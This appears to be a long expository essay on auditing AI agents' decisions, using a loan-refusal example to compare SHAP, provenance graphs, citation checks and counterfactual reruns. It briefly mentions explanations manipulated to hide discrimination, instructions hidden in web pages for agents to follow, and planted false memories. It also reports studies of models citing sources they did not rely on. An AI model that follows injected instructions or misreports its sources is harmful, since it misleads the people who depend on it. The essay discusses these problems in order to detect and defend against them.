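An explanation can be faithful to the model a lender deployed even if another model would have been equally accurate. But suppose the lender has since replaced that model, and an analyst explains last year's refusal by running SHAP on the new one. The analyst may get the same refusal and a sensible list of factors, but the list can still be wrong about why the original model refused the application. The new model's accuracy would not reveal the mistake.

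Explanations can also be deliberately deceptive. Krishna and colleagues cite earlier research showing that LIME and SHAP can be manipulated and are open to "fairwashing", in which an organisation makes an unfair system look fair. Broadly, a system can discriminate in real decisions while a standard explanation method attributes those decisions to harmless factors. An auditor who sees only the explanations would have trouble detecting this.

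A lender with a stake in the explanation can mislead people without cheating. It can legitimately choose the method, the background data, the number of runs and, for a counterfactual explanation, which set of changes to report. In the Lending Club example, the lender could truthfully tell the applicant to ask for a smaller loan, or just as truthfully mention income and credit history. If there were doubts about how the system treated people with short credit histories, the lender would be more comfortable giving the first answer. Each answer would be defensible on its own, and the applicant would never see the alternatives.

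A lender would lose much of this freedom if it fixed those choices before any decision was disputed. It could commit to one method, one set of background data and one rule for choosing among counterfactuals, and store these settings with each decision. It could then no longer pick the explanation that suited it after a complaint arrived, although the post-hoc method would still have all the technical limits above.

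### From predictions to agents

These results all concern a model that turns one input into one output, the setting where LIME and SHAP should work best. Even a perfect method of this kind would miss the loan agent's misreading, because it treats the wrong income figure as part of the input.

Chaduvula and colleagues tried to compare the older methods with diagnosis from execution logs. They began with a simple task, classifying job advertisements as IT or non-IT. When they altered the text slightly, the explanations were fairly stable, with a rank correlation of 0.86 for a logistic regression and 0.61 for a small neural network.

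They then took logs of agents at work on two benchmarks. TAU-bench Airline has 50 customer-service tasks, such as rebooking flights, and its agent ran on OpenAI's o4-mini. AssistantBench has 33 tasks that involve finding information on the web, and its agent ran on GPT-4.1. GPT-5, which was not told whether each run had succeeded, read the logs and flagged violations of six criteria, such as choosing a suitable tool, keeping to the plan and tracking the state of the task.

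On the airline tasks, GPT-5 flagged failures to keep track of the state in 53% of failed runs and 19% of successful ones. Runs with this flag succeeded 37.5% of the time, compared with 73.5% for runs without it. The loan agent's misreading is a mistake of this type. But GPT-5 flagged incorrect tool calls more often in successful runs (45%) than in failed ones (32%), perhaps because agents recovered from them or were attempting more complex actions.

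Chaduvula and colleagues included SHAP in the comparison by turning each airline run into six yes-or-no values, one for each criterion, and training a logistic regression to predict success from them. SHAP then ranked alignment with the user's intent, state tracking and correct tool use as the most influential. The ranking helps a team decide what to improve across many runs, but it cannot show which step went wrong in a particular run because the six values don't record individual steps.

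The experiment supports its conclusion less strongly than the paper suggests. SHAP received only GPT-5's flags, not the agent's inputs or tool calls, so it could not have located a faulty step. Nobody measured whether the flags were correct. The numbers are also small, with 16 flagged state-tracking failures in total. AssistantBench had only two successes, too few for any comparison. The published rates correspond to 31 successes and 19 failures, but the paper reports 28 and 22. The paper's argument that an explanation needs a record of the steps to identify one of them is still convincing.

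Diagnosis from a log is also post-hoc. It has an advantage over LIME and SHAP only because software recorded what the agent received and did at the time. *Interpreting Agentic Systems* concludes that transparency must be a design requirement rather than an optional diagnostic for later.

### Finding the faulty step in a finished log

Errors can be hard to find even in a complete log. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang and colleagues (2025) collected logs of failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems. Human annotators marked the agent responsible for each failure and the step where the decisive error occurred. The best automated method identified the right agent 53.5% of the time and the right step only 14.2% of the time.

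TRAIL, a benchmark that Deshpande and colleagues released the same year, tests how well a model can find and classify the errors in 148 long, annotated logs. The best model at the time, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 11%.

Both sets of scores come from early 2025 models, and models have improved too much since then for the scores to show what a current one could do. The reasons the task is hard are likely to last longer. Errors build on each other, and a run may visibly fail long after the step that caused the failure, as in the loan case. Identifying the decisive step also requires an inferred link, which the log alone cannot confirm.

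Wang and colleagues catalogued 26 benchmarks and data sets relevant to tracing agents and found none that tests the complete chain of provenance. A high score at locating errors would therefore not show that a model could identify the evidence that supported each decision.

Recording checkable values makes the search much easier. If the loan agent has to write the income it extracted into a labelled field, with a link to its source page, a short program can compare that income with the figure on the page in every run. Otherwise, a person or a model has to find the income in a long passage of text.

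### Rudin's case for interpretable models

The best-known critique of post-hoc explanation is computer scientist Cynthia Rudin's 2019 article *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead*. Her central argument is that an explanation separate from the model must be wrong in some cases, because if it always matched the model, nobody would need the original. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong in the other 10% of cases, and the person reading it usually can't tell whether their own case is one of them.

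Rudin also disputed the assumption that readable models are less accurate. For data in tables with meaningful columns, she argued, the difference is often small or absent once analysts have prepared the data well. Her main example was COMPAS, a proprietary tool that American courts use to assess the risk of reoffending. A short list of rules using age, sex and the number of previous offences predicted rearrest about as accurately. Multiplicity supports her argument, because if many different models perform about equally well, one of them is likely to be simple enough to read. She suggested that for certain high-stakes decisions, nobody should deploy a black box if an interpretable model performs as well.

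A lender gains nothing by having a language model make the loan decision itself, because the rule is only a division and a comparison with 40%. But no short list of rules can read bank statements and other documents in every layout, follow an applicant's emails and decide what to request next, so the lender would have to give up the agent or accept an opaque component.

Some researchers are trying to close that gap. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) extend Rudin's complaint to language models, arguing that post-hoc tools explain a model that nobody trained to be explainable. For instance, a tool may show that a model contains some information without showing that the model uses it. Their alternative, Steerling-8B, routes its computation partly through concepts with human-readable labels. They work for Guide Labs, which builds such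 models, and they report that Steerling-8B comes within about 10% of the average benchmark results of similar-sized models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computing power. The result makes an interpretable language model look more feasible than it did in 2019, but Steerling-8B is small, at 8 billion parameters, and does not yet give the lender a replacement for a leading model.

Defenders of post-hoc methods start from this practical problem. The methods add no work to training and can be used on existing models, including a commercial model that the lender can query but not retrain. Fernández-Loría and colleagues add that replacing a black box may be impossible when a decision comes from several models working together. They also point out that a readable model does not automatically explain a particular decision. Someone with the full text of a large decision tree still has to work out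 what would have changed the outcome for one applicant.

Explanations produced after the decision are easiest to defend when they are used for debugging. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* treats them as signals to use alongside other ways of testing a model. If SHAP attributes a medical model's prediction to a watermark in the corner of an X-ray, an engineer can remove the watermark and check whether the prediction changes. If the explanation was wrong, the engineer has lost an hour. A loan applicant who receives a wrong explanation has no model to test it on and may spend a year paying off the wrong debt.

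One can also validate a method for a stated use, as Bilodeau and colleagues recommend. A lender that wants to tell people which change would reverse a refusal can take a sample of past refusals, make the suggested changes, rerun the model and count how often the decision reverses. This would show whether the method's counterfactuals hold for that model, but not whether the method can detect discrimination, which needs a separate test.

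Used in this way, post-hoc explanations can meet some of the requirements of accountability. Each one explains a specific decision. Counterfactuals also give the applicant something to act on, and the lender can verify each one before sending it by querying the model once to see whether the change would have reversed the refusal. Faithfulness is harder to establish, because a verified counterfactual shows how the model responds to that change but not how it reached its decision. An outsider can check the explanation only by repeating the calculation with the same model, input and settings, which the lender must have saved at the time. For an agent, the input includes every document and tool result it received.

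## Recording the data an agent used and the steps it took

Explaining an agent's decision takes more than saving every document and tool result it received. If a loan agent opened nine documents before it declined an application, an investigator also has to know which one the income figure came from and what the agent did with that figure. To record such connections, engineers already have two widely used options: PROV, which describes where things came from, and OpenTelemetry, which describes what a program did and when. Both are older than today's language-model agents, and neither covers these agents completely.

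### PROV and OpenTelemetry

PROV is a data model published in 2013 by the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets many of the web's technical standards. It describes something's history as a graph with three kinds of node. An entity is a thing with fixed content, such as a file or a number. An activity is something that happens over a period of time, such as a calculation. An agent is anyone or anything that bears responsibility, so the term covers people and organisations, such as a credit agency, as well as software.

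Relations connect the nodes. An activity *used* one entity and *generated* another. An entity is *derived* from another if its content came from that entity, whether by copying, calculation or some other change. Other relations attribute entities to agents and record that one agent acted on behalf of another. The arrows in a PROV graph run from a result back to its sources, so anyone can trace a decision by following them.

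A record of what a step used and generated does not show which outputs were derived from which inputs. Suppose a step used a bank statement and a credit report, and derived an income figure from the first and a debt figure from the second. If the record lists only the inputs and outputs, it allows four possible derivations, though only those two are real.

OpenTelemetry is an open standard for monitoring programs that run across many machines. It records each operation as a span, which has a name, a start and end time, the identity of the span that started it, and any other details the developer attaches. A trace is the set of spans that belong to one request, usually arranged as a tree. For the loan agent, the top span might cover the whole application, with spans under it for fetching the statement, calling the language model and checking the rule. An engineer can see that the model took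 four seconds or that the credit agency's server returned an error.

The tree shows which operation started which, but not where the data went. The model call and the rule check appear under the same parent, but nothing links the income figure the model call produced to the one the rule check used. Developers can add that link by attaching an identifier for each piece of data to the spans, and software can then turn the spans into a PROV graph. They also need to keep every trace. Monitoring teams often store only a sample, which is enough to find slow servers but doesn't help an applicant whose refusal was left out.

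### What language-model agents add

Unlike a conventional program, which reads a known field from a known file, an agent runs searches that return passages nobody chose in advance. The record therefore needs to include the search query, the passages returned and the passages that reached the model, since software often filters the results in between.

Tool arguments, the values a model writes when it calls a tool, also need a record of where they came from. Wang and colleagues give the example of an agent that retrieves a web page and later sends an email. An ordinary log contains both events, but it may not show whether the recipient's address came from the user's instruction, the web page or the model's own reasoning. This matters for security because attackers hide instructions in web pages, hoping an agent will follow them.

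Agents also save notes to memory and read them in later runs, and they delegate tasks to other agents. Both can leave a trace incomplete. If a second agent reads the bank statement and replies only "income: 3,000", the first agent's log ends at that message unless something links it to the second agent's run.

Wang and colleagues put all this into one graph by dividing it into evidence units and execution units. An evidence unit has content that someone can compare with other content, such as a passage, a tool output, a memory item or a claim. An execution unit is an event with an actor and a time interval, such as a search or a tool call. Ordinary logs often put a call, its arguments and its result into one record. The graph splits these up so that an investigator can check whether the call took place and, separately, whether its result is correct.

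### Which links software can log

Wang and colleagues call this graph execution provenance. Its typed edges cover nine relations in four families, which differ in what it takes to establish their relations.

| Family | Relations | Example from the loan case | How to establish it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Procedural | uses, generates, updates | The extraction step used the statement | Software logs it; for updates, the memory store must keep versions |
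| Causal | triggers, depends on | With a higher income figure, the rule check would have given a different result | Someone changes the item and reruns the step; software can log a trigger if it started the step itself |
| Derivational | derives | The figure 3,000 came from the statement | Someone compares the contents, or the agent declares the link |
| Semantic | supports, contradicts, invalidates | The statement contradicts an income of 3,000 | Someone compares the contents, or the agent declares the link |

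A log supplies the procedural links and a few of the causal ones, but establishing the others requires an experiment or a judgement. Whether a passage supports a claim depends only on their content, so a passage can support a claim even if no agent has ever read it. People can disagree about how strong the support has to be, so Wang and colleagues want the threshold set before labelling starts.

PROV already has use, generation and derivation in the same sense as Wang and colleagues' scheme, and weaker versions of four of the scheme's other relations. It has no equivalent of support or contradiction, because it records how things came to exist and does not compare what they contain. The scheme does not treat order in time as a relation, because two neighbouring steps in a log may be unrelated.

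Their classification seems too strict about derivation in one respect. When ordinary code divides 1,290 by 3,000, the developer knows what the result derives from and can have the software record that as reliably as it records which data was used. The judgement is needed when a language model produces the figure, because the model may have taken it from the document it was given, from another document, or from no source at all.

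### The loan refusal as a graph

Here is the refusal as a chain of entities and activities, starting from the source:

1. The statement file, in the version the agent fetched, shows a monthly income of 3,400.
2. An extraction step, carried out by the language model, used the statement file.
3. The extraction step generated the income figure, 3,000.
4. A calculation used the income figure and the debt figure of 1,290 from the credit report, and generated the rule input, 43%.
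5. The rule check used the rule input and the limit of 40%.
6. The rule check generated the decision, "decline".

An investigator reads the record from the bottom up. The rule check is correct, because 43% is over the limit. The calculation is also correct, and the 1,290 matches the credit report. That leaves the income figure, which the extraction step took from its only input, the statement file. The file lists 3,400 instead.

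The agent took the income figure from the bank statement, so a citation to the statement would have looked valid even though the statement does not support the figure.

The lender can use the graph to find the faulty step without looking inside the model. The graph does not show why the model misread the page, but the lender can rerun the extraction step on the same file to investigate. The lender can also follow the links forwards from the wrong figure to see what else used it, such as a letter to the applicant or a note in the agent's memory.

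The search was easy because the extraction step had a single input. Suppose the model had also been given an old application form that listed an income of 3,000. The log would list both documents as inputs, and the investigator could not tell whether the model had misread the statement or copied an outdated figure, which are faults that need different fixes. Developers can avoid much of this ambiguity by giving each step only the material it needs.

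### PROV-AGENT, a working implementation

Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues (2025), in *PROV-AGENT*, extended PROV to cover agents and built software to collect the records. Most of them work at the Oak Ridge and Argonne national laboratories in the United States, where agents are starting to steer scientific experiments. They observe that agent frameworks often record prompts and responses but keep them separate from the rest of the workflow, so nobody can see what a particular response affected.

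The data model adds new node types for an agent's use of a tool, calls to a language model, prompts, responses, and the language model, including its provider and settings. The graph links each call to the prompt and language model it used, the response it generated, and the tool that relied on it. Each response is also attributed to the agent. The same graph includes ordinary computing tasks, their data, and details such as which processor ran each task.

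The system, which extends an open-source program called Flowcept, takes little code to set up for collecting records. A developer adds one line above each tool's function, and the system saves the inputs and outputs whenever the tool runs. A wrapper around the language model saves each prompt and response, along with the settings used. A central service merges these records into one database while the workflow is running.

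Souza and colleagues demonstrated this on a workflow that mimics one under development for a metal 3D printer. Sensors measure each layer as the machine prints it, a physics model predicts the results of several possible adjustments, and another program scores them. An agent using OpenAI's GPT-4o then chooses one. Each choice feeds into the next, and a print can have thousands of layers, so a bad early decision could spoil the part.

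The paper describes five queries, including one that traces a decision back to the first data behind it. This query goes from the decision to the tool that made it, then to the scores, the predicted results and the previous layer's decision, and from there to the sensor readings and the scientist's original setup. Another query starts from a faulty decision and searches backwards for the cause and forwards for everything affected.

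Two of the queries are meant to retrieve more than the graph contains. One is meant to find the reasoning behind the agent's decision, but it retrieves the model's response, whose link to the decision is only declared. The other is meant to show how a decision influenced later activities, which it finds by following records of use and generation. It would return every later layer, even if the agent had seen the earlier decision and ignored it.

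Souza and colleagues call their evaluation preliminary. The printer's sensors did not yet have a live connection to the simulation, and they give no figures for how much the recording slows the system, how much storage it needs or how often it misses something. The work shows that one graph can hold an agent's decisions together with the tasks around them, and that people can query it to answer useful questions. How well the recording works in daily operation is still unknown.

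### Turning the record into sentences

A loan applicant has no use for a provenance graph, so Huynh and colleagues built a service that turns provenance into plain sentences. Their method starts with a domain expert (in their case a legal expert), who writes an example of each explanation that the law or the business requires. Engineers then work backwards from these examples to find out what the application has to record.

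The finished service has four stages:

- *Logs.* Whenever the application makes a decision, it sends the service the relevant values, such as the identifier of a credit record and the name of the company that supplied it.
- *Provenance templates.* A template is a small piece of PROV graph with blanks in it, for example "record __ came from provider __". The service fills in the blanks from the logs, and does so only when someone asks for an explanation.
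- *Queries.* A query starts at the decision and follows derivations back, through however many steps there are, to the records that the explanation needs.
- *Explanation sentences.* Each sentence has a grammatical plan with slots for the results of the query. Language software fills the slots and handles the grammar.

One plan produces a sentence that begins "Your credit score was impacted by" and lists items such as a salary and a late payment, each with the number of the record it came from. For the bank's own staff, the same plan produces "the borrower's credit score" instead. For the loan agent, a similar plan could produce "We took your monthly income of 3,000 from the bank statement you sent on 1 March", which would let the applicant spot the mistake.

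Huynh and colleagues simulated two cases, credit card applications and school places, with help from a credit reference agency and a local education authority. They could not use the real data, which were personal.

| | Credit cards | School places |
|---|---|---|
| Explanations required | 7 | 4 |
| Sentences | 34 | 12 |
| Provenance templates | 11 | 7 |
| Queries | 11 | 4 |
| Sentence plans | 22 | 11 |
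| Development time in person-days | 29.6 | 3.2 |
| Hours per sentence | 6.5 | 2 |

The headline figure of two hours per sentence comes only from the school case. The credit card work took longer, partly because the engineers were still building the service. Huynh and colleagues consider the school figure more representative and call it an upper bound because they had only basic tools.

That seems optimistic for anyone starting from scratch. Three of the paper's authors did the engineering, so they knew the method well, and they estimated the time from the dates of their first and last code changes. The figure leaves out the legal analysis and the work of connecting the service to a real decision-making system. It is better evidence of how long it takes to add another sentence once everything else is in place. Read that way, it is encouraging, because a lender with a working record could explain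 quite a lot without much more work.

The engineers had to revise earlier work 13 times, sometimes because a sentence in an explanation needed data that the templates had not captured. They could add the data and rerun the decisions because they were working in a simulation, but a lender that finds such a gap after launch can fix only its future records. Writing the explanations before the system goes live is therefore worthwhile, even if nobody plans to send them yet. Eight staff at the credit agency and four on a school admissions team gave overwhelmingly positive feedback on the usefulness of the results, though none were applicants or parents.

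The templates should work for an agent that chooses its own steps, because each template typically describes one activity and the queries can follow a chain of any length. The explanation sentences are less flexible. If the agent emailed an employer to confirm an income, and nobody had written a sentence about employers, the record would contain the email but the explanation would leave it out.

### Where the trace breaks

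If a file or web page changes after an agent reads it, PROV can treat each version as a separate entity, but the software still has to save the version the agent read. Souza and colleagues' graph typically holds pointers to data files stored elsewhere, which is sensible for large scientific data sets. If someone overwrites one of those files, the pointer still works but leads to the wrong content. A hash of the file would reveal the change but could not restore the old text. If the lender might need to show an applicant or a court what the agent saw, it has to keep a copy.

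Memory causes similar trouble over longer periods. Say the loan agent saves "monthly income 3,000" to its memory, and a year later the same person applies for a credit card. The agent reads the note without opening any bank statement and declines again. The record of the second decision ends at the note unless the note links to the original statement and the run in which the agent wrote it. Wang and colleagues recommend saving this history when the agent writes the note, including the source, the time, the agent responsible and how it transformed the original. They also recommend marking whether the agent observed the information, extracted it from a document or inferred it.

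Overwriting a memory can make an old decision look inexplicable. If someone corrects the note to 3,400 and the memory store keeps no earlier versions, an investigator who traces the refusal will find an income that should have led to approval. Deleting a bad note has the same drawback. Wang and colleagues prefer to keep the note and mark it as invalid from a certain date.

All the memory systems in Wang and colleagues' survey support writing and retrieving memories at least partly, but none fully handles conflicts between memories or checks them against evidence. The tools that do better are security systems that monitor an agent from outside, but they keep information about a memory only until the session ends. These gaps are also a security problem, because attackers can plant false memories through ordinary conversations or web pages, and the effects may appear much later.

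Summaries lose sources even within a single run. Long tasks can involve more text than a model can take in at once, so agents commonly replace earlier material with a summary. If the summary covers 20 documents, a log can show only that any later claim might come from any of the 20. Wang and colleagues label such connections "support-candidate", meaning that content could have travelled along this path but nobody has checked whether it did. A developer can reduce the uncertainty by making the agent attach a source to each fact it carries into the summary. These are declared links, but a program or a person can check each one against the original documents.

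Retries are easier to overlook because software often repeats a failed call automatically and logs only the successful attempt. For example, the extraction step might first return the correct income of 3,400 in a badly formatted reply, which the software rejects before asking again. The second reply might be well formatted but give the income as 3,000. An engineer who sees only the second reply will conclude that the model misread the statement, and will miss the more useful finding that it gives different answers to the same question.

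Yu (2026), in *From Goals to Aspects, Revisited*, observes that current agent frameworks apply logging inconsistently, and proposes wrapping each action in code that writes a log entry before it starts, another when it finishes and another if it fails. An attempt that crashes halfway would then still leave a log entry. The wrapper has to go around each attempt, because wrapping the whole retry procedure would record only one action no matter how many attempts took place.

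Developers also have to choose how much detail to record. They can log whole runs, single steps, the individual values passed to tools, the separate claims in an answer, or every fragment of text the model produced. More detail takes more storage and exposes more private information. Even recording every word that passes through the model would not establish which claims the evidence supports. Wang and colleagues therefore suggest that a team building an agent for audit should log at the level of steps, and spend the rest of its budget on the ability to rerun decisions and on a careful procedure for human judgements.

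For the loan agent, step-level logging would be slightly too coarse if the extraction step returned a paragraph about the applicant's finances. The income figure needs its own entry because the next step uses it. Wang and colleagues say elsewhere in the survey that agents with tools need records of individual values. A reasonable compromise is to log steps in general and add separate entries for the few values that rules or tools depend on.

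### What a complete record would still leave open

It is hard to say how well any existing system handles these problems, because none of the benchmarks that Wang and colleagues catalogued tests the complete chain of provenance. They grouped most of the benchmarks into six families and rated each family by its best member. Even so, no family got the top rating for testing the relations between items or whether an agent can use its record to recover from a mistake. Their catalogue is a curated selection, so a suitable benchmark may exist outside it.

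Closing the gap would require repeatable runs with the correct links already labelled, rather than more tasks of the usual kind. The correct links are often debatable, since two careful people can disagree about whether a passage that was present but unnecessary counts as a dependency. Completeness is also hard to measure, because a record doesn't show what is missing from it. Wang and colleagues suggest running agents in a test environment that logs everything and scoring other recording systems against those logs.

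Even a complete log would show only which items the agent received, not whether they affected its decision. According to Huynh and colleagues' sentence about the credit score, a salary and a late payment had an impact, but the query behind that sentence only collects the credit records from which the decision derives. A late payment could be among those records without affecting the result. Likewise, the loan agent's log might list nine documents when the refusal depended on only one.

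## Finding out which inputs changed the decision

An agent's decision depends on an item if changing the item would have changed the decision or its likelihood. A log cannot establish this, but it narrows the search, because a document that never reached the loan agent in any form cannot have affected the refusal unless the model memorised its contents in training.

An investigator can read the sources that the agent cites, or change an input and rerun the agent. A developer can also build the agent so that software controls which data can reach each decision.

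### Citations the agent writes itself

Citations are very easy to produce, and readers can check them. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024) considers a citation faithful only if the source supports the statement and the model relied on the source to produce it. Most studies measure only whether the source supports the statement.

Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References*, tested seven language models with an automated checker, SourceCheckup, using 800 medical questions and 58,000 pairs of statements and sources. Depending on the model, between 50% and 90% of responses were not fully supported by the sources they cited. Even for GPT-4o with web search, about 30% of individual statements were unsupported. In an earlier version of the study, *How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?*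 (2024), the checking model agreed with a panel of doctors 88% of the time.

Newer models find real, relevant pages but still often misreport them. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on research questions that required web searches. For the leading commercial models, over 94% of links worked and over 80% led to a relevant page, but the pages supported only 39% to 77% of the facts attributed to them. More searching made this worse. As the limit on tool calls rose from 2 to 150, the share of facts supported fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6.

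The scores may be a little harsh, because Onweller and colleagues applied a citation at the end of a passage to every uncited sentence before it, and counted a fact as unsupported if the judging model's verdict was uncertain. Other tests give different rates. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites one benchmark where accuracy ranged from 78% to 94%, and another where the best system scored 65% for citation quality. Developers have also released stronger models since these tests. A lender would have to measure the rate for its own agent and documents.

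To find where errors enter when several agents share the work, *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) compared what each agent wrote with what it had received. In Nvidia's AI-Q, a system that writes research reports, 3.8% of the snippets taken from single documents had errors, compared with 62.0% of the summaries that combined several documents. The agent that coordinates the others and assembles the report introduced 84.7% of the errors in the final reports. Around 31% of that agent's errors were unsupported claims, and the rest were lost or incomplete citations. The automated labels matched human ones only 76% of the time, but the gap between single-document snippets and multi-document summaries is too large for that mismatch to explain. The gap is another reason to have the loan agent extract figures from one document at a time.

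A citation can also be correct without being the source of the answer. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, gave a small open model five passages per question and had it cite one for each sentence. They then copied four words from one of its sentences into a passage it had not cited, and asked again. The citation moved to the altered passage 9% to 15% of the time on three sets of Wikipedia-based questions, and 3% of the time on a set based on web pages. Without the four words, the citations did not change. In one case, the model correctly named the actor who played the Joker in a Batman film but, after the alteration, cited the plot summary of a cartoon, even though the article on the actor was still among the passages. The experiment shows that a model can choose a citation for superficial reasons, but it does not show what the answer depended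 on.

Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, replaced a value, such as a date, with a false one everywhere in the passages and asked the question again. A model that still gave the original value had answered from memory. Across six open models with up to 14 billion parameters, 1.2% to 15.7% of the classifiable claims came from memory. The four larger models attached citations to 89–100% of these claims, about as often as to claims from the passages.

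Software that checks whether a passage supports a claim did no better than chance at separating the two groups. A model that already knows the answer can cite a passage that agrees with it. The exact rates are less certain because they depend on how implausible the false value is. For one model, the rate rose from 4.6% when the false date was 2 to 5 years off to 16.3% when it was 120 to 200 years off.

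A model is unlikely to have memorised a particular applicant's income, but it might well have memorised a typical salary for the applicant's job or another lender's debt limit. It could use either of those figures even when it cites the lender's own policy.

### Replacing an item and rerunning the agent

Abbas and colleagues' test is one example of a general method: change one item, keep everything else the same, and see whether the result changes. Because agents behave partly at random, the investigator has to compare probabilities. If x is the original item and x′ its replacement, the effect of the item is

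effect = P(decline | x) − P(decline | x′)

Suppose the lender lets a language model weigh the whole file instead of having ordinary code apply the 40% limit. An investigator restores the agent to the point just before the decision and runs it 100 times with the original income figure of 3,000. It declines 92 times. With the corrected figure of 3,400, it declines 31 times out of 100. The estimated effect is 0.92 − 0.31 = 0.61, and its standard error is

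√(0.92 × 0.08 / 100 + 0.31 × 0.69 / 100) ≈ 0.054

The 95% margin of error is about twice that, so the true effect probably lies between 0.50 and 0.72. The wrong income greatly increased the chance of refusal, but something else in the file leads the model to refuse nearly a third of the time.

That is an average over many runs, but the applicant wants to know about one. Suppose each run that used the wrong income were paired with a run that had the same random draws and the correct income. Since the wrong income led to 92 refusals and the correct income to 31, between 23 and 31 of the 100 pairs must end in refusal both times. The correction would therefore have turned 61 to 69 of the 92 refusals into approvals. Sampling error aside, the chance that this applicant would have been approved with the correct income is between 66% and 75%. A court could reasonably conclude that the error probably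 caused the refusal.

The reruns with the original figure are as important as the others, because an agent that refused once might approve the same file on a second attempt. *ReplayRCA* (2026), a protocol for diagnosing failed runs, calls this control a placebo. It replays the agent's own action at the same step and subtracts the resulting success rate from the success rate with a corrected action. It uses five continuations of each kind, which is far too few to measure the effect in a single case precisely. Halving the margin of error takes four times as many runs.

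Without such a control, an irrelevant step can look decisive, because restarting an agent at an early step also reruns every later step, including the decisive one. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) deals with this by looking for the last step at which a fresh decision still changes the outcome. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (Mahale, 2026, draft) proves that in a simple four-step chain, an irrelevant step and the decisive one get identical scores if the investigator compares the reruns only with the original run.

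Mahale reuses the original run's random draws for all later steps, so that irrelevant steps score exactly zero. But the decisive step also scores zero in about one run in ten, because its direct effect and its effect through a later step cancel out. A zero in one case therefore does not prove that an item was irrelevant. Both papers tested their methods on artificial chains of steps, so it is not yet clear how often this happens in real agents.

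The choice of replacement matters too. Deleting the bank statement might lead the agent to decline because the file is incomplete, and we would learn little about the effect of the income figure. Replacing 3,000 with 3,400 and leaving the rest of the file unchanged is usually better. Deletion makes more sense for search results, because the agent could easily have received a different list. *Bridge Evidence* (2026) removes one of ten results and replays the agent from that step. Guide Labs' Steerling-8B avoids part of the problem because, as Madsen and colleagues explain, its training included inputs with missing words, so an input with a gap resembles its training data.

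The investigator also has to replace every copy of the item. Abbas and colleagues first changed dates in the text of the passages but not in their titles, which roughly doubled the measured share of answers from memory. In the loan case, the old income might remain in a summary, a memory note or a message from another agent.

Reruns also need a safe environment, or the agent might send its emails and make its payments again. Shah uses simulated tools for this reason. A lender can supply saved tool results instead, but there will be no saved result if the changed agent asks for a document that the original never opened.

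### When either of two items is enough

Changing one item at a time fails when two items each suffice. Suppose the agent copied the wrong income into both its summary of the bank statement and its summary of a payslip, and that either figure is enough to make it decline:

| Figures corrected | Declines in 100 runs |
|---|---|
| Neither | 92 |
| Bank statement only | 92 |
| Payslip only | 92 |
| Both | 31 |

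Correcting either figure alone has no effect, so an investigator who tests them separately will conclude that neither mattered, even though together they account for 61 percentage points. The opposite mistake occurs when a refusal requires two errors. Correcting either one prevents the refusal, so each seems fully responsible, and their separate effects add up to more than the total effect.

The Shapley values behind SHAP can also divide the effect among items. In the table, each figure would get 30.5 points. In Shah's artificial test, where a failure occurred only if two steps both went wrong, the method gave those steps 0.44 and 0.45 out of a true total of 0.91. As with SHAP, equal scores don't show whether both errors were necessary or either was enough, but the four rows of the table do.

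Testing every combination soon becomes impractical. Nine documents have 512 combinations, which take 51,200 runs to test at 100 runs each. Correcting the documents singly and in pairs takes 4,600 runs, including the baseline, and finds any case in which either of two documents was enough to produce the decision. It would miss cases in which any one of three documents was enough.

ContextCite, which Cohen-Wang and colleagues introduced in 2024, reduces the computation needed to explain a single model call. It divides the text given to the model into sources, such as sentences, and repeatedly removes random groups of them. Each time, it calculates the probability of the model's original answer given the remaining text. It then fits a simple formula that adds up a weight for each remaining source, with most weights kept at zero. Because it removes many sources at once, it can find two that duplicate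 each other, although a sum of weights cannot exactly represent the fact that either one is enough.

Abbas and colleagues tested whether ContextCite, run with 64 random removals per claim, could distinguish claims the model made from memory from claims it took from the passages. It scored 0.507, where 0.5 is chance. They suggest that removing a passage often makes little difference because the model can get the same answer from another passage or from memory. The test covered one model and only 35 claims from memory. The result is a reason not to treat ContextCite's weights as proof of where an answer came from, but it doesn't show that ContextCite fails at its intended task of finding passages that contribute to an answer.

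The best signal Abbas and colleagues found compared the model's predictions for the disputed value with and without the passages, but it still mostly detected the model's prior knowledge. One model could supply the right value unaided for 220 claims, but followed the altered passage in 191 of them. When they used the signal to flag suspicious citations, more than half of the flags were wrong. The method also needs word probabilities that closed frontier models do not expose.

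### Why identical runs can end differently

Language models usually choose each word at random from a list of likely ones. A setting called temperature controls how much these choices vary. At zero, a model should always pick the most likely word and give the same answer to the same prompt, but on commercial services the answers often still differ.

The cause is rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. A server processes many customers' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch, which varies with load, can change the order of the additions. Researchers at Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, identify this varying load as the main reason that nearly all such services give inconsistent results (quoted in Willison, 2025). The differences are tiny, but they can change which word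 the model picks when two are almost equally likely, and everything after that word may then change too.

Mahale recounts that the lab's researchers sent the same prompt 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All the answers matched for the first 102 tokens (words or parts of words) and first differed at the 103rd. The researchers then rewrote the low-level calculations so that batch size no longer affected the order of the additions, and all 1,000 answers were identical.

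This makes the model slower. In one of the lab's tests, a job that normally took 26 seconds took 42 seconds with the improved version of the new code. Morph's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2026), a post by a company that sells code-editing models, reports an overhead of about 34%. A lender could reasonably accept the slowdown when rerunning disputed decisions, even if it wanted the faster version for daily work.

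Exact repetition also requires the same hardware and software versions, according to Mahale, so the lender has to preserve the whole setup. The lender can do this for a model on its own machines, but a customer of a commercial service depends on the provider, which may change its servers or withdraw the model. Shah could replay a local model exactly by fixing its random seed and running one request at a time. For hosted models, Shah instead reports how often the replayed actions match the originals. Mahale recommends ignoring any effect smaller than the variation between reruns in which nothing changed.

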